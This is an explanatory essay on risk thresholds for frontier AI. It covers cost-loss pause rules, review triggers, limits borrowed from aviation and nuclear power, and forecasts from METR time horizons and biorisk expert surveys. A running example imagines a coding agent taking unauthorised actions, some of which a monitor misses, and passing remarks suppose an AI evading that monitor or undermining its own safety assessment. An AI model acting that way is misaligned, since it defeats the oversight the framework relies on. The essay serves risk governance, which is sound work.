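### From a risk limit to everyday limits

A major breach is a good event on which to set a risk limit, but it is of little use for daily management because the company may go years without seeing one. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to turn such a limit into quantities that staff can measure.

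A developer starts by setting a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Ideally, this specifies a probability, an amount of harm and a time period. Where the harm is hard to measure, the developer can describe a scenario in words and put a number only on its probability, such as "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

The developer then sets paired limits on a key risk indicator, a proxy for the danger such as a model's score on a hacking test, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its limit, the control indicator must reach a matching level. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million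 in damage below 1%. Any two of the three quantities (the tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator) determine the third.

For the coding agent, the risk indicator could be the rate of unauthorised actions and the control indicator the share of them that a monitoring program blocks. A simple model of the risk is:

> chance of a breach ≈ number of unauthorised actions × share not blocked × chance that an unblocked action causes a breach

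Suppose the agent runs a million sessions in 90 days, and one in 2,000 unblocked unauthorised actions leads to a major breach. To keep the chance of a major breach within a 2% limit, the company can let through about 40 unauthorised actions, since 40 ÷ 2,000 = 2%.

| Unauthorised actions per 10,000 sessions | Total in 90 days | Share the monitor must block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 80% |
| 4 | 400 | 90% |
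| 8 | 800 | 95% |

When the rate doubles, the company can look up what to do in the table without arguing again about how much risk is acceptable. If the monitor can't reach the required share, the agent loses its access. Campos and colleagues apply the same principle to development, which they would pause until the controls are good enough.

The one-in-2,000 figure is the weak point. If the true figure is one in 500, a monitor that blocks 80% of 200 unauthorised actions leaves a risk of about 8%, and every indicator still looks fine. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts to connect test results to real harm, but concede that such links are still hard to establish. The company also needs to watch for changes outside its own logs, because a newly published attack could make each unauthorised action more dangerous without making them more common.

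A company facing several risks can treat its risk tolerance as a budget to divide among them. Campos and colleagues would let a developer allocate more of it to valuable abilities, such as coding, and less to others. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar budget for the components of a single AI system. Both approaches still require someone to decide how large the budget should be.

### The cost-loss rule

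One way to set the threshold comes from weather forecasting, where people must decide, for example, whether a 10% chance of frost justifies protecting a crop. If protection costs C and would avoid a loss L, it is worth paying for whenever the probability of the loss is greater than C ÷ L. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces this standard method to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977.

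A pause would not prevent every breach, since an attacker may already have stolen a password through the agent. Let p be the probability of a breach if the agent keeps running, and let a be the share of the loss that a pause averts. The expected costs are:

> keep running: p × L
>
> pause: C + p × (1 − a) × L

Pausing is cheaper when C is less than p × a × L, which means when:

> p > C ÷ (a × L)

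Suppose a pause costs $40 million and averts 80% of a $2 billion loss. The averted loss is $1.6 billion, so the company should pause when the probability of the loss exceeds 40 ÷ 1,600, or 2.5%. At 2.5%, both options have an expected cost of $50 million. At 4%, the expected cost is $80 million for running and $56 million for pausing, so a pause saves $24 million on average, even though 24 out of 25 such pauses turn out to be unnecessary.

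The company's original 2% trigger would be right if a pause averted the whole $2 billion. The same calculation can be reversed to find how much any trigger assumes a pause will avert. A company that pauses at 2% is acting as if a pause averts a loss 50 times its cost, so the trigger is wrong if its managers don't believe that.

The pause level depends heavily on the company's estimates. If a pause costs $80 million, the level rises to 5%. The $2 billion must be the average loss over all the breaches that count as major, and a breach that exposes 1,000 people's records would normally cost far less. If the average is only $200 million, the pause level is 25%. The company should either define "major" more narrowly or accept a higher level, because a definition that includes small breaches shouldn't be paired with the cost of a huge one.

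The threshold also depends on whose losses count. If customers and the public bear three quarters of the damage, a company that counts only its own $500 million share will wait until the risk reaches 10%. The formula also ignores the threat a breach can pose to the company's survival, because it counts a 2% chance of losing $2 billion the same as a certain loss of $40 million. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $2 billion has reason to pause at a lower probability.

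The rule takes the forecast at face value, a term *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) uses for acting on a probability without checking its reliability. If breaches happen twice as often as the forecasters predict, a forecast of 1.25% means a true risk of 2.5%, so the company should act when the forecast reaches 1.25%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which applies the rule to decisions about when to send a case for review, points out that a wrong probability costs money only if it leads to a different action. If the true risk is 4%, a forecast of 3% does no harm, but a forecast of 2% leaves the agent running at an expected cost of $24 million. Forecasters should therefore put most of their effort into cases near the threshold.

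### Why the review level should be lower

The company doesn't have to choose between pausing and doing nothing. It can pay for a review and pause only if the review finds a problem. Suppose a review costs $0.5 million, raises the alarm in 90% of the cases where a breach would otherwise follow, and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. Compared with leaving the agent alone, the expected saving in millions of dollars is:

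> p × 90% × (1,600 − 40) − (1 − p) × 10% × 40 − 0.5 = 1,408p − 4.5

The review costs half a million dollars, catches most breaches and leads to some needless pauses. If p is the probability of a breach, the review's expected saving is 1,408p − 4.5 million dollars, which is positive once p is above about 0.32%. An immediate pause has an expected saving of 1,600p − 40 million dollars, which is more than the review saves only when p is above about 18.5%.

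| Forecast | Saving from an immediate pause | Saving from a review first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | −$36.8 million | −$1.7 million | Keep running |
| 1% | −$24.0 million | $9.6 million | Review |
| 5% | $40.0 million | $65.9 million | Review |
| 25% | $360.0 million | $347.5 million | Pause |

The 2.5% level still applies to the forecast after the review. If the forecast starts at 1%, it rises to about 8% when the review raises an alarm, and the company pauses the agent, but it falls to about 0.1% when the review finds nothing, and the agent keeps running. A sensible trigger for this company would be to review when the forecast is above 0.3% and pause if the updated forecast is above 2.5%.

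Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to order a test. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that a final test is worth doing only if its result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. For the coding agent, a review is not worth doing when the risk is 0.1%, because even an alarm would leave it below the 2.5% threshold, or when the risk is 25%, because a clean result would still leave it above.

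The 18.5% threshold applies only if the review takes no time. If the review takes a week and the risk is spread evenly over the 90 days, the company should pause immediately once the probability reaches about 12%. If it takes a month, the threshold falls to about 5%. A slow review is a reason to pause at a lower probability, or to restrict the agent during the review.

The calculation also covers only one review. If the forecast stays at 0.5% all year and the company orders a review every Monday, it will spend $26 million on reviews and can expect about five pauses from false alarms. Most of those reviews would cover the same agent and produce no new information. After a clean result, the company should wait to order another review until something changes, such as the model, the safeguards or the known attacks.

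Managers may feel that 2.5% is far too low a probability for shutting down a profitable product. Doctors seem to react similarly in their own work. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed five studies of how likely tuberculosis has to be before a doctor should treat it when no further test is available. Calculations that weighed the harms of the disease against those of the treatment mostly gave 2–3%. But most doctors said they would not treat a patient below 20–50%.

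One explanation is that doctors feel worse about harming a healthy person through treatment than about leaving a sick person untreated. In a Rwandan study of 28 health workers, including cost and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. The doctors may also have been right about things the formula left out, such as the strain on crowded clinics. If a manager objects to a 2.5% threshold, the company should ask what the calculation leaves out, so that it can add the missing factor before an alarm occurs.

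### Fixed limits on risk

The cost-loss rule is uncomfortable because it lets an owner accept more danger the more money a system makes. Regulators in older industries often set a limit that doesn't depend on profits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Campos and colleagues calculate that this equals one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

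The British nuclear industry uses two thresholds for the risk of death, which Ziosi and colleagues quote per plant per year. A risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which in practice means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

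Some limits are stricter for larger accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a Dutch rule under which the permitted probability falls with the square of the number of deaths. An accident that kills 100 people must be 100 times less likely than one that kills ten. A rule based on expected deaths would require only a tenfold reduction, so the Dutch rule gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people.

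Copying a number from another industry is risky, because the total risk it allows depends on the unit. If the coding agent runs a million one-hour sessions in 90 days, aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour allows a 0.1% chance of a breach, which is 25 times stricter than the cost-loss level. If the sessions last six minutes, the same limit allows only 0.01%. The aviation limit is also meant for accidents that could kill everyone on board, while a data breach usually doesn't kill anyone.

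At the AI Action Summit in 2025, British officials and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, brought together AI developers and experts from aviation and nuclear power. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* reports that some participants had deeper doubts about comparing AI with those industries. They repeated the familiar concerns that frontier AI is new and that there are few accidents to learn from, and added that its many uses make its risks hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

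That reply is only partly convincing. Nuclear engineers could estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of separately tested parts, such as pumps and valves, but nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a research institute that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, adds two differences. The worst accident in a mature industry falls far short of human extinction, and a reactor can't deliberately undermine its own safety assessment, as an AI system might.

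These objections are weaker for the coding agent than for catastrophic risks. They are also objections to trusting the estimates, and a company with no numerical limit still has to make the same estimates, but less openly.

### Risk thresholds as a basis for capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but think risk estimates are too unreliable to base most decisions on. They therefore recommend that companies first set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do. If risk estimates improve, risk thresholds could be used more directly.

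Suppose a company decides that its model may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a major attack on a power grid. Experts estimate that a model able to complete certain hacking tasks would add about that much. The company makes success on those tasks its capability threshold, with a safety margin, and tests the model for it. Staff can then base the release decision on the test result instead of debating the probability of an attack.

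Deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit has the advantage of moving the argument about risk to an earlier stage, when less money is at stake and there is more time to consult outsiders. But the threshold can go out of date. If power companies improve their defences or criminals get better tools, the same capability carries a different risk, and the company has to derive the threshold again. It should therefore record the risk limit and the estimates behind each threshold, and set a date for checking them.

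Expert opinion gives this approach moderate support. For their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. The survey ran in September and October 2024, and 166 experts took part.

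| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| If a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk is a challenge | 1.23 |
| Thresholds should be at least partly quantitative | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should be used to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
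| Exceeding a risk threshold should settle the decision by a strict rule | 0.00 |

The experts much preferred a risk threshold that triggers a review to one that automatically blocks a release. This is consistent with setting a low probability for review and a higher one for a pause, although the survey did not ask about such probabilities. They were more willing to endorse a stop when a company could not make a dangerous model safe. The statement that the company should then pause development and deployment scored 0.83.

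The experts rated expert opinion, thresholds from other industries and cost-benefit analysis about equally as methods for choosing the limit, with scores of about 0.6. They were neutral about inferring an acceptable level from the risks people take in everyday life, such as driving. Participants from private companies were roughly neutral on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, averaging −0.08, while the other participants averaged 0.70.

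Schuett and colleagues call their findings suggestive. Every question was optional, respondents understood some terms differently, and a long questionnaire about thresholds may have given them the impression that thresholds are a good idea. The survey is also two years old, so the experts were judging the risk estimation methods of that time.

### When the loss has no upper limit

The most serious objection to the cost-loss rule concerns human extinction. As the loss L grows, the threshold C ÷ L approaches zero. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. The company would then have to pause at any probability above zero, and nobody can prove that the probability is zero.

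A very large finite loss causes almost the same problem. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each gives a loss of $80 quadrillion. If a $40 million pause would avert 80% of that loss, the company should pause once the probability reaches about one in 1.6 billion. No forecaster can distinguish that from one in 100 million or one in 100 billion, so the trigger would depend on a number that nobody can estimate.

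If catastrophe counts as an infinite loss and a pause leaves any chance of it, perhaps because another developer goes ahead, then pausing and continuing both have an infinite expected loss. The formula therefore can't rank them.

One solution is to cap the probability of catastrophe and use the cost-loss rule only for less severe harms. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more graduated approach, with several categories of expected harm and responses fixed in advance for each. The strictest version is a red line, an outcome or ability that no benefit can justify. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to arms control, humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints. In the 2024 survey, the statement that companies should pause when a model crosses a red line scored 1.27, well above the score for pausing at a capability threshold.

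A cap on the probability of extinction keeps the decision from depending on the value of humanity's future. However, someone has to choose the cap, and any choice looks bad. With eight billion people alive, a yearly cap of one in 10,000 allows an expected 800,000 deaths a year. No test could show that a model was below a cap of one in a billion, even though that cap sounds more responsible. The cap also has to cover all developers together, because ten companies that each reach a cap of one in 10,000 create a total risk of about one in 1,000.

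Companies often prefer to count only marginal risk, the risk their own model adds. This is partly reasonable, since pausing a system can avert only the harm that system would have caused. The Frontier Model Forum also considers safety frameworks most useful where a model is more than an equally effective substitute for existing tools. Koessler and colleagues favour marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, but insist on measuring the increase in absolute terms. They note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

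Deciding what to compare the model with is difficult. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a world without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently specify which they mean. Suppose each new model may increase risk by at most 0.2 percentage points over the models already on the market. If ten developers release models in turn and each adds 0.15 points, every release passes, but the total risk rises by 1.5 points. Measured against a world without modern AI, the second release would already exceed the limit.

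Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem, and Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn of a slippery slope towards accepting ever more dangerous models. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, some companies' policies allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. The essay *marginal risk is bs* compares this with a careless biology laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, which the existence of other careless laboratories would hardly excuse.

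Using marginal risk doesn't remove the infinity either, because a tiny increase in the chance of an infinite loss is still infinitely bad. Marginal risk should be used to work out what a pause would achieve, and a cap should apply to the total risk.

Defenders of continued development also argue that pausing can be dangerous because it may delay medical research or security tools, or let a less careful rival take the lead. If so, the developer should compare the probability of catastrophe with and without the pause. If a pause removes 0.10 percentage points of risk from the developer's own model but adds 0.04 points by helping a rival, the net reduction is 0.06 points. If the rival's lead adds 0.15 points instead, pausing makes a catastrophe more likely, and even someone who considers the loss infinite should oppose the pause.

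The argument that someone worse will go ahead if the developer pauses is the best answer to the claim that an unlimited loss always justifies a pause, but it is also the easiest to abuse. The developer has a financial incentive to rate its rival as highly reckless, and the rival can make the same argument. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A developer relying on this argument should publish its estimate of the rival's effect before the trigger fires and explain what evidence would change it. Otherwise, the developer can use the argument to override any trigger, whatever the probability.

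## Forecasting capability and harm before release

The company now knows the probabilities at which it would review or pause the coding agent, but before release it has no customer logs, so it has to forecast the risk from other evidence. It can look at past models to see how quickly abilities are growing, use a risk model to connect those abilities to a breach, and ask experts to estimate the links that nobody has measured.

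### Extrapolating a capability trend

METR's time horizon is the best-known trend of this kind. It measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent itself usually finishes much sooner. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it had become hard to tell what scores on benchmarks, or standard tests, meant in the real world.

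According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an agent six attempts at each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In its usual form, the curve is:

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and b controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If b is 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person about seven hours and 20% of those that take 108 hours.

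An attacker who can retry might accept a 20% success rate. Ten attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one success if they were independent, but attempts at the same task are not. On tasks near its time horizon, a GPT-5 agent that METR tested always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where retrying helps.

METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

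Suppose the company thinks an agent with a 160-hour horizon, about a month of full-time work, could break into a customer's network by itself. It wants a stronger safeguard in place before its agent reaches that horizon. Going from 27 hours to 160 takes log₂(160 ÷ 27), or about 2.57, doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the agent would reach 160 hours in 9.2 months, in late August 2027.

That date is only a median, and the doubling time is uncertain. One simple way to represent the uncertainty is to assume that the logarithm of the doubling time follows a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 0.3, which is an illustrative figure, there is an 80% chance that the doubling time is between about 2.5 and 5.3 months. The time by which there is a 10% chance of having reached 160 hours is then:

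> 2.57 × 3.6 × e^(−1.28 × 0.3) ≈ 6.3 months

The −1.28 is the point on a bell curve with 10% of the probability below it. Other levels work the same way. The last column assumes the safeguard takes four months to build, as in the earlier example.

| Chance that models have reached 160 hours | Months from the report | Date | Latest start on the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | Early April 2027 | Early December 2026 |
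| 10% | 6.3 | Late May 2027 | Late January 2027 |
| 50% | 9.2 | Late August 2027 | Late April 2027 |
| 90% | 13.6 | Early January 2028 | Early September 2027 |

A company that plans around the median date has an even chance of being too late. If it will accept only a 10% chance, it must have the safeguard ready three months earlier. The cost-loss rule can help it choose a date. If starting earlier costs an extra $3 million and would avoid an expected loss of $30 million from running the agent unprotected, the company should have the safeguard ready by the time the chance reaches 10%.

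### How far to trust the trend

The calculation treats 27 hours as exact, but the figure is uncertain. Long tasks are expensive to test on people, so when METR revised its task set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and estimated the others. METR (2026) reported that the revision lowered the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the best estimate to 2.3 times. By May, though, METR was warning that the revised set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

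The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the human times matter in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by including failed human attempts and the uncertainty about each task's length. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the true horizon today is 62 hours instead of 27, the median time to reach 160 hours falls from 9.2 months to 4.9. If it is 12 hours, the median rises to about 13.6 months.

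An error in the starting point could matter as much as the uncertainty about the pace, depending on how the company defines its threshold. An error that lengthens every human completion time by the same factor cancels out if the threshold is "160 hours as METR measures it", but counts in full if 160 hours stands for a real month of an attacker's work.

The pace has also changed. In METR's original data, horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A forecaster who used that figure today would expect the crossing in 18 months, twice as long as the recent trend implies. With the illustrative spread of 0.3, there is only about a 1% chance that the doubling time is seven months or more, which seems overconfident given how recently that pace held. A careful forecaster would widen the spread, which would make the 10% date earlier and the 90% date later.

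The pace could also increase. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup. If the doubling time of horizons halved from here, the median crossing would be 4.6 months away.

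Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts in response. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would exist before 2029. In November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027. A company with a trigger tied to their forecast might have had to act that day, although nobody had released a new model. The company also could not have checked the evidence it was acting on, because Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative.

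Probabilities far from the median are especially unstable. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives her median as 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. If the rest of her distribution had the same shape, it gave roughly a 1% chance of passing 100 hours. Then Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by 5 March she guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

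Her median had risen about fourfold, but her probability of passing 100 hours had risen from around 1% to more than 50%. A trigger set at "a 10% chance of 100 hours this year" would not have fired on her first forecast but would have fired seven weeks later. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January median, though it comes from a different set of tasks and doesn't settle which forecast was better. Before relying on a small probability, a company should ask the forecaster how much it would change after one surprising model, and treat the trigger as fragile if it would change a lot.

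Equal multiples of time aren't equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty barely increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. This steady relationship is mildly reassuring for a forecast that starts at 27 hours, although the longest tasks have the least data.

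### Benchmarks and real work

METR's standard tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the results. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where answers are also easy to check. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, so progress may be slower on tasks that are harder to check.

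METR's November report included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, newer models such as Opus 5.5 had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

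*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. It compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures that Google and OpenAI published on work inside their companies, including OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80% reliability, Naam put the best models' benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work, which implies a real horizon of about 12 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

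The comparison has weaknesses, and Naam responds to several of them. The index he used to infer the horizons may not be the best one, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data, and some tasks that staff give an AI may be impossible. But even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, a 27-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do any 27-hour job.

How much this matters depends on the harm. For a threshold such as replacing a company's research staff, the benchmark trend will probably give too early a date, because research involves a lot of judgement. A break-in is more like a benchmark task, because the attacker either gets the records or doesn't, and usually knows which. The coding agent's company therefore has less reason to discount the trend than a company forecasting automated research, though a real network is still messier than a test one.

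### From capability to harm

To estimate the probability of a breach, the company needs a model of how the agent's abilities could lead to one, even if its forecast of the 160-hour date is perfect. Engineers call this kind of analysis probabilistic risk assessment. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate how likely a sequence of failures is to damage a reactor's core.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of this method for general-purpose AI. Assessors look for hazards by going through a list of the system's aspects, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access. For each hazard, they trace the steps by which it could cause harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.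 A workbook combines the results into a report card.

Two of the coding agent's aspects would be "can read files" and "has passwords for live systems". Working forwards, the assessors might suppose that the agent opens a password file and copies its contents into a log that outsiders can read. Working backwards from stolen customer records, they might notice that a thief would need both a password and a way into the network, and that the agent could supply either. They would then test how often the agent does these things. Wisakanto and colleagues give a similar example, in which assessors use theory to identify possible routes to sensitive information and testing to find out which work.

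An AI system has no parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways nobody anticipated. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic. They therefore recommend estimating probabilities in broad bands, such as factors of ten, rather than as exact figures.

A broad probability range can be enough for some triggers. If the chance of a breach is estimated at 1% to 10%, the company should order a review, because the whole range is above its 0.3% review threshold. But the range is too wide to determine whether to pause, because the 2.5% pause threshold falls inside it.

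To get a narrower answer, the company can put a range on each link in the chain. Suppose it expects a million sessions in the first 90 days and its experts are 90% sure of each of these ranges:

| Link | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions per 10,000 sessions | 4 | 2 to 8 |
| Share that the monitor misses | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Chance that a missed action causes a major breach | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400 |

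The best guesses give 400 unauthorised actions, of which the monitor misses 40, and a 2% chance of a breach. That chance is 40% if every estimate is at the bad end of its range and 0.1% if every estimate is at the good end.

Those extremes overstate the uncertainty, because three independent estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at once. The first two links are each uncertain by a factor of two and the third by a factor of five. When the errors are independent, the logarithms of the factors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

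> combined factor = e^√((ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 5)²) ≈ 6.6

The 90% range for the chance of a breach is therefore about 0.3% to 13%. Uncertainty grows with the length of the chain. If each link is uncertain by a factor of two, the combined uncertainty is a factor of four for four links and a factor of eight for nine.

The best guess of 2% is also the wrong number to compare with the trigger, because the probability of a breach is the average over the whole distribution, which is between 3.5% and 4%. The average is higher than the best guess, which is the middle of the distribution, because the risk can't fall far below 2% but could be many times higher. A company that multiplies its best guesses together gets 2%, which is below its 2.5% pause level, and releases the agent. It would hold the release back if it kept the ranges around those same estimates.

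Doing this properly requires no special mathematics. A computer can draw a random value for each link from its range, calculate the chance of a breach, repeat this 10,000 times and average the results. This also shows which link to study. If the company learned the exact rate of unauthorised actions, the 90% range would shrink only slightly, to about 0.3–12%. If it reduced its uncertainty about what follows a missed action from a factor of five to a factor of two, and the best guess stayed the same, the range would shrink to 0.6–6.6% and the average would fall to about 2.6%. The company should therefore spend its money on finding out what happens after a missed action, for example by paying security staff to try to turn such actions into breaches of a copy of a customer's system.

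The calculation is wrong if the links aren't independent. A more capable agent may take more unauthorised actions and be better at evading the monitor. In that case, the errors in those estimates go in the same direction, and the range widens back towards the extremes. The result is also too low if there are routes to a breach that nobody thought of. The assessors can't estimate those individually, but they can add an allowance for them and justify its size.

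A trend forecast can feed into a chain like this one. Suppose the chance of a breach in 90 days is 1% with an agent below the 160-hour threshold and 9% with one above it. For any future period, the forecast is:

> 1% + 8% × chance that the agent has passed the threshold

This reaches the 2.5% pause level when the chance of having passed the threshold is about 19%. Under the earlier assumptions, that happens after 7.1 months, two months before the median crossing. The company can therefore have a good reason to pause its agent before it believes the agent has probably become dangerous.

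### Asking experts

Some links between capability and harm can't be tested safely. For example, nobody can run an experiment to see how many people a chatbot would help to start an epidemic, so forecasts of that risk depend heavily on expert opinion.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the most detailed attempt, a 2025 study of the risk from large language models. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, including heads of leading laboratories, and 22 generalists, most of whom had excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asked them for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their answers would change in 13 scenarios in which AI models reached certain abilities by early 2026.

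The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. The increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, only months after the survey. Most participants had thought AI would not do so until after 2030. AI had probably also gained a second ability in the study, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

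A little arithmetic shows how much depended on that timing. For any one forecaster, the baseline has to be an average of the risk with the ability and the risk without it:

> 0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the probability that AI gains the ability by the deadline, and r is the risk if it doesn't. Since r can't be negative, p can't be more than 20%. Group medians don't have to obey this rule exactly, but a forecaster who gave both figures must have thought AI was unlikely to gain the ability by the deadline. Once AI had gained it, 1.5% was a better estimate than 0.3%.

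Suppose a government had set a trigger at a 1% yearly risk. The baseline forecast would not have reached it, but the conditional forecast would have once the o3 result was known, without another survey or another argument about what the test meant. The main attraction of conditional questions is that experts can answer them before anyone knows the test result, when a company or government has less reason to want a particular answer.

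There are two reasons not to make the change automatically, though. The experts were badly wrong about how soon AI would pass the test, so they may also have been wrong about what passing it implied. If the test was easier than they thought, passing it is weaker evidence that AI could help a terrorist. The 1.5% also isn't purely the effect of better troubleshooting, because an expert imagining that AI passes the test by 2026 would probably imagine that it had improved in other dangerous ways too. An official who received the o3 result should have treated 1.5% as a reason for an urgent review, and asked the same experts whether they still stood by that estimate.

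The study also asked how safeguards would change the risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass their safety rules and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders, which would remove about 89% of the increase over the baseline. The institute's summary says the scenario also assumed that developers kept their most capable models closed, so outsiders could not download them. This condition is demanding because no single company controls what other developers release.

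With a 1% limit, the trigger would fire without these safeguards but not with them. A conditional forecast can therefore give a condition for restarting as well as a reason to stop. Someone still has to test whether the safeguards work as well as the experts assumed.

The research group Active Site has since tested one part of the chain in a laboratory trial, which gave randomly chosen participants access to language models and measured the effect on their laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that generalist forecasters predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together.

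The forecasters also said that a fivefold improvement in a future trial would go with a doubling of the chance of an outbreak. If a share f of the risk is proportional to the skill tested and the rest doesn't depend on it, a fivefold improvement multiplies the total risk by 1 + 4f, which equals two when f is 25%. The forecasters were therefore answering as if about a quarter of the risk depended on the people and skills in the trial. By their reckoning, a company that multiplied its risk estimate by five after such a result would overstate the danger.

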